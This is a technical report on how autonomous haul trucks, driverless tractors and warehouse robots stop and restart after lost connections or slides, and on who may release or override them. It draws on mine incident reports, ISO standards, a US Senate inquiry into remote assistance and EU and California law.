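Suppose a haul truck is traveling at 40 km/h with a two-second time limit. Its brakes take half a second to respond, then slow it by 2 meters per second every second. The truck travels about 59 meters before it stops. A three-second limit adds 11 meters.

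A shorter limit causes more unnecessary stops. If the network loses 5% of heartbeats at random and the system sends two a second, a two-second limit stops a truck whenever four in a row go missing. That would happen about once every 23 hours for each truck, or about once an hour in a fleet of 25. A three-second limit stops a truck only when six in a row go missing, which would happen about once every 16 days across the whole fleet.

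Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when a truck passes behind a pit wall, so a mine should set the limit using its own network records. It should also improve coverage where trucks often lose contact, because a longer limit hides the gaps in coverage without fixing them.

A heartbeat shows that the connection works, but the farmer may have fallen asleep beside the tablet. A periodic check-in tests whether someone is watching by requiring a response. The semi-autonomous dozers at Wilpinjong required one after at most 12 passes.

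If the farmer has to check each of ten tractors every half hour, at 15 seconds per check, that takes five minutes of every hour. A single check-in for the whole fleet would be quicker, but it would show only that the farmer is awake. Either way, if the farmer falls ill just after checking in, the tractors could work unsupervised for almost half an hour.

A missed check-in and a lost connection can have different default responses. If the connection still works, anyone with a stop button can halt the tractor, so it could reasonably finish its pass and stop at the end of the field. A tractor that has lost its connection might not receive a stop signal, so it should stop sooner.

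### When a truck cannot stop

Stopping in place also assumes that the brakes can stop the machine. Ten of the 53 Western Australian incident summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed describe trucks losing traction on wet roads. Three of them show how differently a slide can develop:

- In February 2016, a truck slid on a road that a water cart had just sprayed. It kept within its lane for about 45 meters, then drifted out and braked heavily. It slid another 20 meters and came to rest about 4 meters outside the lane.
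- In July 2017, an empty truck lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved ramp with a 7-degree slope. It slowed to 9 km/h under medium braking, then left its path, which triggered the hardest braking. It slid sideways into the bank of earth beside the road.
- In May 2018, a truck slid down a ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side when it passed from wet ground to dry.

No other vehicles were nearby in these three cases. But in March 2019, an empty truck slid into the path of a loaded one in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine. The empty truck had been traveling at only 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. In February 2020, another truck hit the back of a driverless truck on a ramp after rain. Nobody was inside any of these trucks.

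The physics of a ramp shows why braking may not be enough. Let μ be the grip between tires and road, θ the slope and g the acceleration due to gravity. On the way down, the fastest rate at which a truck can slow is:

$$a = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

A truck going 47 km/h down a 7-degree ramp needs about 18 meters to stop once the brakes are on if its grip is 0.6, and about 113 meters if its grip is 0.2. With a grip of 0.1, gravity pulls the truck downhill harder than the tires can resist, so it speeds up even with its brakes fully on. These grip values are illustrative, since the summaries don't give measurements.

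Braking also uses some of the grip that the tires need for steering, so a truck that brakes as hard as possible on a curve may have too little grip left to follow it. In the 2016 and 2017 incidents, the hardest braking began after the truck left its planned path. A rule of braking hardest once the truck is off its path makes sense for a steering fault on a dry road, but during a slide it may take away the steering that could bring the truck back.

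According to the times recorded in the 2017 incident, the truck slowed from 47 to 9 km/h in about five seconds under medium braking. It took another four seconds to stop after the hardest braking began, so it was slowing less than a third as quickly. This fits the idea that harder braking made things worse, but the truck may have reached a wetter part of the ramp.

Engineers at the mine concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking during a slide "may not have been the optimal response". They don't test an alternative, so the incidents don't show which response would have worked best. A manufacturer should compare gentler braking with full braking on wet ramps before choosing a default.

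Slowing the truck before it slides is more dependable. At 20 km/h with a grip of 0.2, the truck on the 7-degree ramp would need about 21 meters to stop instead of 113. But someone has to decide when the road is too wet. Mining Technology reported that the state's 2015 code of practice contained no specific guidance on heavy rain beyond suspending operations in bad weather. A mine therefore needs its own rule, such as halving the speed limit when rain starts and keeping trucks off ramps until someone has inspected them.

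People near the trucks should not rely on them to stop either. In January 2018, a light vehicle crossed an intersection less than ten meters from a driverless truck, which had to brake. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop. The same decision could be fatal on a wet road, where a truck might not stop in time.

### Moving again after the connection returns

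In other incidents, the machines stopped successfully but became dangerous when they restarted. On February 11, 2019, a driverless truck reversed into a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. The back corner of the moving truck hit the parked truck's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. The cab was empty and nobody was hurt.

A news report quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues said that a truck was reversing when it lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's laser sensors detected a vehicle behind it and the truck stayed still, but then it reversed into the vehicle.

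Fortescue's chief executive said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree, saying there seems to have been some kind of failure involving the connection between the truck and the control room. The published accounts don't explain why the truck moved after detecting the obstacle, so they don't establish that the outage caused the collision.

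If the news report is right, the default response to a lost connection worked but the restart did not. Restoring the connection should let the machine and the control room exchange information again, but should not by itself make the machine move. Before it restarts, the machine should check that its old order is still valid, its position is correct and nothing has entered its path while it was stopped.

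The control system also needs up-to-date information about the stopped machine. In October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp, and the mine created a single lane for others to pass it. A worker who came to recover the truck drove it manually into the path of a passing one. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that the restarted truck did not broadcast its position immediately, and nothing in the cab indicated this to the driver. The truck should have stayed locked until the control system had received its position.

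### The near miss in Report 286

A more dangerous restart happened at another Western Australian mine in December 2019. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), published by the state's mining regulator at the time, describes what went wrong:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and some vehicles lost their connection.
2. Two driverless trucks stopped nearby. They still had a connection, but the control system projected a safety bubble around vehicles that had lost theirs, and the trucks could not enter it.
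3. Staff thought that the trucks had lost their own connection and could not resume driving by themselves. They sent two workers to recover the trucks by hand.
4. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.
5. As the workers moved to board the trucks, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its connection. Its safety bubble disappeared.
6. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.
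7. One worker got into a cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in exception mode, in which the system keeps a truck's brakes on because of a particular problem. When the problem clears, the truck can return to autonomous mode and continue. In suspended mode, the truck stays stopped until someone deliberately releases it. On the screen described earlier, exception mode would count as "waiting", not "safe to approach".

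The trucks had lights that showed their mode, but the workers did not notice them. DMIRS also found that people did not fully understand how the trucks behaved in each mode, and that earlier communication problems may have made the workers less alert to danger. The trucks did not detect the people about to board.

Staff knew about a communications failure but misjudged which vehicles it had affected. If the control room had suspended the trucks before sending anyone, that mistake would probably not have put the workers in danger. The trucks were still connected, so a remote command should have been able to reach them.

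### Why the stop must latch

An ordinary stop ends when its cause is removed. In the Report 286 incident, the trucks had stopped because of the safety bubble around another vehicle, so removing the bubble allowed them to move. The workers beside the trucks were a new reason to stay stopped, but the system had no record that they were there.

After a latched stop, a machine may move only when every cause has gone and a person has released the latch. If staff had latched the two trucks first, deactivating the last vehicle would have removed one reason for the stop but left the latch in place. The trucks would have stayed still even though everyone had misunderstood why they had stopped.

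A truck that pauses for a passing grader can usually continue by itself, and making the controller release it each time would add many decisions. But a stop should latch as soon as anyone presses a stop button, asks to approach the machine or sends someone to recover it. It should also latch if the machine hits something unexpectedly, as the Wilpinjong dozer did when it hit the excavator and kept pushing.

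Latching a machine remotely is harder when its connection really has failed, because the control room cannot confirm that the command arrived. The machine could latch its own stop after, say, ten minutes without a connection, since by then someone may be on the way. It also needs a switch that a person can reach from a safe place without climbing aboard. On a farm, this could be a handheld stop that signals the tractor directly, without the phone network.

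A latch is only one part of approaching a machine safely. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues describe a procedure for approaching an autonomous truck, developed with people from the industry. The truck must be stationary before anyone approaches. Workers lock the area from a specially equipped vehicle, which must stay there, and shut down the truck's engine by remote control. Lights on the front of the truck confirm that the engine is off and the brakes are on. A truck on a slope needs a separate risk assessment because it could roll.

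Workers can see the edge of the locked area on the vehicle's screen but not when they are on foot, so they could walk out of it without noticing. Cones or another visible boundary would help. DMIRS also suggests considering whether staff could move stopped trucks without boarding them, either by driving them remotely or by having them follow another vehicle.

### What the standards require

Mines can follow ISO 17757, the international safety standard for driverless mining and earth-moving machines. Its first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), requires a way to stop every machine from a safe distance. A remote control system must also let the operator stop all the machines they control. After such a stop, someone must intervene before a machine can move again.

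The same edition requires a machine to show when it is in approach mode, in which it will not move unless someone intervenes on board. It also recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous mode and a flashing green one for manual mode. Under these rules, a machine without a blue light would not necessarily be safe to approach, so workers should look for the approach signal.

The first edition has a chapter on communication failures, but its rules on stopping set no universal time limit for a lost connection. The rules advise suppliers to state the expected and maximum delay between a stop command and the brakes engaging. A mine needs these figures to calculate how far a truck could travel before stopping. Buyers should check the exact requirements in the current second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024.

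The restart rules in the 2017 edition might not have prevented the near miss in Report 286. They cover stops that a person triggers with the stop systems, but the two trucks had stopped automatically because of a safety bubble. A mine should therefore ask its supplier which automatic stops can end by themselves and how workers can recognize them.

In 2024, ISO replaced the 2018 edition of ISO 18497, which covers farm machinery, with four parts. The first, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), sets out general principles for starting, operating modes, monitoring and faults. The others cover obstacle protection, the areas where machines may work alone, and testing. ISO says particular machines need more specific standards. The first part doesn't apply to work on public roads, so meeting it doesn't show that a tractor can safely cross one.

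The European edition, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), includes a table showing which requirements of EU machinery law the standard's first part covers. That part covers the requirements on starting and power failures, but the table marks those on stopping and control-circuit failure as "not covered". A manufacturer must therefore show in some other way that its tractor meets them. The tractor may still have a safe stop, but a label with this standard's number isn't enough to prove it.

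ISO 3691-4, whose current edition dates from 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. It divides a warehouse into zones, partly by how much room people have to get clear of a truck. A truck's zone helps determine how fast it may travel and how it must protect people. A warehouse manager should ask the vendor to demonstrate what a truck does in each zone when the network fails, and which stops need a manual reset.

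A more general standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017, confirmed in 2023), sets requirements for preventing unexpected starts while people are in the danger zone of any machine. Its methods include keeping a stop command active (essentially a latched stop), disconnecting the power mechanically and immobilizing the moving parts. A farmer making a repair under a tractor's tool should also block the tool in place, because a software latch cannot hold up a heavy tool if the hydraulics fail.

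### The cost of caution

Stopping more often reduces output. If the fleet of 25 trucks has one unnecessary stop an hour in total, and the stop takes ten minutes to clear, the mine loses ten of its 1,500 truck-minutes per hour, or about 0.7%. If the stopped truck also holds up five others for those ten minutes, the loss rises to 4%.

Unnecessary stops can also reduce safety. If someone has to visit the truck each time, one stop an hour means 24 trips a day among moving machines. Keeping a truck stopped after every brief network failure until someone resets it might protect people from unexpected restarts, but it could also send far more people into the area where trucks restart. The mine should fix the network and, where possible, let someone check and release the truck remotely.

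If stops are frequent, operators may also start clearing them without looking. Hassall and colleagues describe how a controller overrides a stop after someone in the field has checked for an obstacle, and they warn that many false stops can make people complacent. The controller could also release the wrong truck, or act on one worker's approval while somebody else enters the area.

A careless release is especially dangerous because a truck may travel some distance before its obstacle detection is fully working again, as Hassall and colleagues point out. Until then, the check before the release may be the only protection. Suppose a person is near the truck at one in every 1,000 stops. With 24 stops a day, this happens about nine times a year. An operator who clears 10% of stops without looking would miss someone about once a year.

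To make a careless release less likely, the screen could show the truck's number, a live picture and anyone known to be nearby, then prompt the operator to enter what they found. After release, the truck should move slowly until its obstacle detection is working. A manager can look for stops that the operator cleared within a second or two, which is too quick for a proper check. These are design judgments, and the mine incidents don't show how well they would work.

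The defaults below apply the same reasoning to three machines. The times are also design judgments, and each machine's manual and a site risk assessment should take priority.

| Machine | Trigger | Default | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | No answer about an obstacle | Stay stopped | Someone checks the obstacle using a current picture or on site |
| Tractor | Lost connection | Stop clear of gates and roads if the sensors work, otherwise stop in place; latch after ten minutes | The connection returns, the tractor rechecks its order and path, and someone releases any latch |
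| Tractor | Missed check-in, with the connection still working | Finish the pass and stop at the end of the field | The farmer checks in and confirms the job |
| Tractor | Someone needs to approach | Latched stop with the tool lowered and the engine off | Everyone is clear and someone releases the latch |
| Haul truck | Lost connection | Brake at a rate the road allows; latch after ten minutes or before anyone approaches | The control room has the truck's current position, its path is clear and someone releases any latch |
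| Haul truck | A nearby vehicle loses its connection | Stop outside its safety bubble; latch before anyone approaches | The vehicle's location is known and the path is clear; if latched, someone also releases it |
| Haul truck | Rain or a slippery road | Slow down before ramps; if it slides, use braking tested on wet roads, then latch the stop | Someone has inspected the road and set a safe speed |
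| Haul truck | Someone needs to board | Suspended mode, with the engine off and brakes on | Everyone is clear, the truck is broadcasting its position and someone releases it |
| Warehouse robot | Lost connection | Clear a doorway or emergency exit if the sensors work, then stop | The connection returns and the robot confirms its position, job and path |
| Warehouse robot | A worker crosses its path | Stop without latching | The path stays clear for a few seconds and the robot gives a warning |
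| Warehouse robot | Someone enters a robot-only area | Latched stop for every robot there | Everyone has left and someone resets the area from outside |

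## Who may stop, restart or override a machine

Many of these restart conditions end with someone releasing the machine. A hired worker who sees a tractor heading for a ditch should be able to stop it at once, but shouldn't necessarily be able to restart a stopped tractor, because someone else may have stopped it to clear a blocked tool.

Anyone should therefore be allowed to stop a machine, but only a few people should be allowed to restart it, and fewer still to override a safety function. An override makes a machine do something that a safety function is preventing, such as driving on while its sensors report an obstacle.

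### Why a restart needs more evidence than a stop

Let q be the chance that a machine will kill someone if it moves, H the cost assigned to that death, and S the cost of keeping the machine stopped until someone has checked. Keeping it stopped is worthwhile when qH is greater than S, or:

$$q > \frac{S}{H}$$

If a check costs $30 in lost work and the farm counts a death as a loss of $10 million, the threshold for stopping the tractor is a three-in-a-million chance of a death. A passer-by who sees one chance in 1,000 of a death should therefore stop it. A thousand such stops would cost about $30,000 and save about one life, though about 999 of them would be unnecessary.

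The threshold for a restart is the same three in a million, but the person restarting the tractor has to be confident that the risk is below it. A farmer who judges pictures correctly 98% of the time is not nearly accurate enough for that. The farmer also needs to know why the tractor stopped, who is nearby and whether anyone is working on it.

Unnecessary stops still waste working time and risk a slide on a wet ramp. A button that halts 25 trucks for ten minutes loses the mine 250 truck-minutes, so a bystander's button should normally stop only the machines in the bystander's area. Managers should also avoid blaming people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, or workers will hesitate before the next one.

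### When the operator is right and the machine refuses

A machine that can reject commands may reject a correct one. Suppose stubble catches fire behind a stopped tractor, and drifting smoke makes its front sensor report an obstacle. The farmer can see from the edge of the field that the ground ahead is clear, but the tractor won't move. Similarly, a haul truck might stop under a crumbling pit wall and reject commands to leave because its sensors mistake dust for an obstacle.

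These cases justify an override, but it should cancel only the function that is wrong. The farmer needs the tractor to ignore its smoke-blinded sensor for a few seconds. The speed limit, the other sensors and every stop button should keep working.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), the EU's new machinery law, sets four conditions for running a machine with a protective device disabled. The control system must lock out all other operating modes, allow hazardous movement only while someone holds down a control, keep the machine in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent its sensors from triggering hazardous movement. If a machine cannot meet all four, the manufacturer must provide other measures that make the area safe.

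A control that the farmer must hold down to keep the tractor moving suits the burning field well. If the farmer lets go, falls or loses the connection, the tractor should stop. The control works best when it is handheld and used within sight of the tractor, since a person on site can see things that the cameras miss.

### Advice or direct control

In a 2026 investigation, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies whether their remote staff only advise a vehicle or can also drive it. The table combines the companies' letters with figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

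| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Motional | No | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | As a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but staff have a tool to prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | Only a worst case given: 333 |

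Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. The drawback is that nobody can move a truck remotely when its software is wrong.

Tesla accepts more risk from the operator to avoid that problem. According to Tesla's letter, staff may take direct control only after every other option has failed, and only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The car then limits them to 10 mph. It also checks the connection and its own condition before accepting commands. Tesla says direct control lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

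Waymo's narrower tool lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep a short distance onto the shoulder of a fast road, at fixed steering angles. When Waymo wrote to Markey in February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training.

Low speed limits make delay less dangerous. If the picture reaches the operator 300 milliseconds late, a car has already moved another 27 centimeters at 2 mph or 1.3 meters at 10 mph, and a haul truck at 40 km/h has moved 3.3 meters. The operator's command then takes more time to travel back.

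The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no federal standard limits the delay for remote assistance. It also criticizes Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, partly because the delay is longer. The objection to the delay seems overstated, because the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to read and answer a question, and the car still controls its own braking during that time.

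All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Their letters also give no error rates for the staff's answers, so they don't show which design is safer.

### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

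At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus illegally that morning. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the agent answered as they did.

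The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether the connection was slow. Neither a missing license nor a slow connection seems the most likely explanation. The agents without US licenses work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too. A poor camera angle or a much longer delay could have misled the agent, or the agent could have been inattentive.

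The more general problem is that a machine asks for help when its own judgment is least reliable, which also makes it worse at spotting an unsafe answer. Suppose 2% of operators' answers are unsafe. If the machine could reject 90% of those, only 0.2% of all answers would be unsafe and still get through. But it might reject only 10% of the unsafe answers to its own questions, in which case 1.8% would get through, almost as many as with no check.

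A car's ability to refuse an agent's advice probably works better when the danger is a physical conflict. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could detect the cyclist whatever the agent believed. Beside a school bus, the lane may be empty but still unsafe because a child could step out. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the agent's answers as advice that the system "can decide to use or reject", but the system may not recognize a wrong answer.

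Waymo's software had also made similar mistakes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US auto safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. After a software release in August 2025, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17, about eight weeks before the Austin incident.

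The regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it is reviewing happened after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article doesn't report how many involved a remote agent, so the Austin case may be unusual.

In a safer design, the car would stay stopped if the agent answers "Yes". If the agent answers "No" but the car's cameras still indicate a reasonable chance that the signals are on, the car would ask a second agent or wait for the bus to leave.

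### Limits for a non-expert

A farm or warehouse could divide authority as follows. The limits are design judgments, partly based on the companies' practices.

| Action | Who may do it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a machine | Anyone on site, and the operator | Applies to machines in the area; no reason required |
| Answer a machine's question | Someone who has practiced that type of question | The machine keeps its own obstacle detection |
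| Release a latched stop | The operator, after a check on site | One machine at a time, starting slowly |
| Override a safety function | Someone trained on that machine, with a second person's agreement | Walking pace, a short distance and a control held down |
| Change a safety limit | The manufacturer or its technician | Tested on one machine before the rest |

The software should enforce these limits, because people easily forget a posted rule during planting. Waymo's agents can use only the tools they have passed a test for, and they have no access to the system that controls these permissions. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification until they have retrained, and all agents must recertify every six months. On a farm, a seasonal worker's phone could have the map and a stop button but no release button.

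Robotaxi companies also train their staff for longer than most farmers could manage. Motional's letter describes about 60 days of classroom lessons, closed-course practice and supervised work. May Mobility lets trainees help live vehicles on private roads before public ones. A farmer can similarly practice releases in an empty field before doing one near other people. Operators should not choose their own level of authority, because novices were confident in interventions that achieved little.

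Limits on speed, distance and location reduce the harm from a bad override. If the tractor may travel only 20 meters at 5 km/h, the override ends after about 14 seconds. The override should also work only inside the field boundary, so nobody can use it to send the tractor across a road.

Before a restart, someone on site should walk around the machine and confirm that everyone is clear. If two workers have each stopped the same tractor, both should have to release it before it can restart. Otherwise, one could finish a repair and restart the tractor while the other was still underneath. Factories and workshops use the same principle when each worker puts their own padlock on a machine's power switch.

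The override needs a second person to check independently. Suppose one person misses a hazard 2% of the time. If a second person checks just as carefully and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 0.04% of the time. But if the second person approves half the requests without looking, both miss it about 1% of the time. The second person should therefore see the picture and answer before seeing the first person's answer.

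A lone farmer could call a neighbor or the dealer's support desk. If neither can see the tractor well enough to judge, the farmer should leave it stopped or go to it. The delay may be expensive when rain is coming, but a farmer under time pressure is also more likely to misjudge an override. When someone's life is at risk, a person on site may have to act before a second person answers. The system could allow this from the handheld control and record the action for review.

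A useful log records the question sent to the operator, the picture the operator saw, the answer, who gave it, and what the machine did next. If the Austin incident log had recorded only that the car resumed driving, investigators might have blamed its software alone. Aurora links each recorded session to the person who handled it, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. A farmer could review a few restarts each week with the dealer, including some that went well, since a careless restart can go well by luck.

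### Confirmation and habit

A two-step confirmation can prevent a slip, such as tapping tractor 6 instead of tractor 9. It helps less when an operator wrongly believes the way is clear, because they will confirm the mistake. Operators can also start confirming out of habit, as happened with acknowledging fault messages at the Northparkes mine.

In a 2006 review of computerized prescribing, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since many alerts did not matter for the patient. But if a fleet app shows "Are you sure?" at every restart, its operator could also get into the habit of dismissing warnings. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people supervising machines form this habit.

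The best remedy is to ask for confirmation rarely and use the two-step check only for latched stops and overrides. When the app asks who is standing near the tractor, it could require the operator to open a current view of each side before it accepts "nobody" as an answer.

A manager can test whether operators still look before approving a restart by occasionally showing them a recorded stop where the machine should stay stopped. If an operator approves 10% of restarts without looking, 20 tests have an 88% chance of catching this at least once. The tests should run in a practice mode so a wrong answer cannot move a real machine.

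### What the law requires

The EU's machinery regulation applies from January 20, 2027, with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). Some guides still give January 14, the date before the EU corrected the text.

Several provisions of the regulation support unequal authority. Stop controls must take priority over start controls. When a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. Releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Manufacturers may restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator.

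Restarting normally requires a deliberate action, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this doesn't create a hazardous situation. Losing or regaining a connection must not create a hazardous situation either. Under these rules, the two trucks in Western Australia probably should not have driven off beside workers.

The regulation adds a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery, set out in section 3.2.4 of Annex III according to HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment. CEMA, the European farm machinery industry's association, explains that the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop and restart it remotely. The section allows a remote start only when the machine's protective devices are operating and the supervisor can see its working area, directly or on a screen, so a phone button would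 not be enough for a supervisor with no view of the field.

However, the regulation excludes farm tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor law, but not the machinery mounted on them. It may therefore apply to a small field robot or a warehouse vehicle but not to a large driverless tractor. A farmer should ask the manufacturer which law it used to certify the machine.

An owner who changes a machine's safety system may also take on new duties. HMS Networks warns that a user whose changes create new or greater hazards could legally become the manufacturer. A warehouse that alters its robots' software to bypass a safety function could therefore face a manufacturer's legal duties as well as a warranty dispute.

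Rules on the AI in these machines are less settled. Ståhl and Romani (2026) report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the EU removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery regulation. Ståhl and Romani fear that until then, workers may be unable to find out why an AI braking system failed to detect someone.

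California is stricter about farms. Section 3441 of its workplace safety orders has long required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment while it moves under its own power. Equipment guided by furrows is excepted, but only if the operator stays within ten feet of the controls and the speed is 2 mph or less. In 2022, the state's standards board rejected a request from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor to change the rule. Unless the state has since amended the section or granted an exemption, one person there cannot legally supervise several moving tractors from a tablet, however well trained. A farmer should check the current text before buying.

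Western Australia's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining is guidance on managing risks, including by training people and controlling access to the area, but it doesn't create a license for controllers. The state's work health and safety law separately requires employers to provide the training, instruction or supervision needed to protect people from risks at work.

None of these rules permits an employer to put an untrained person in charge of a fleet. Even in California, employers must instruct workers in the safe use of farm equipment when they first assign them to it and at least once a year afterwards. But the rules do not set a minimum number of training hours or require a robotics qualification. The EU regulation mainly governs how manufacturers design machines, and leaves the protection of users to member states and other EU laws. Those laws require employers to train their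 workers, so a self-employed farmer with no staff may have no legal duty to train before supervising a fleet alone.
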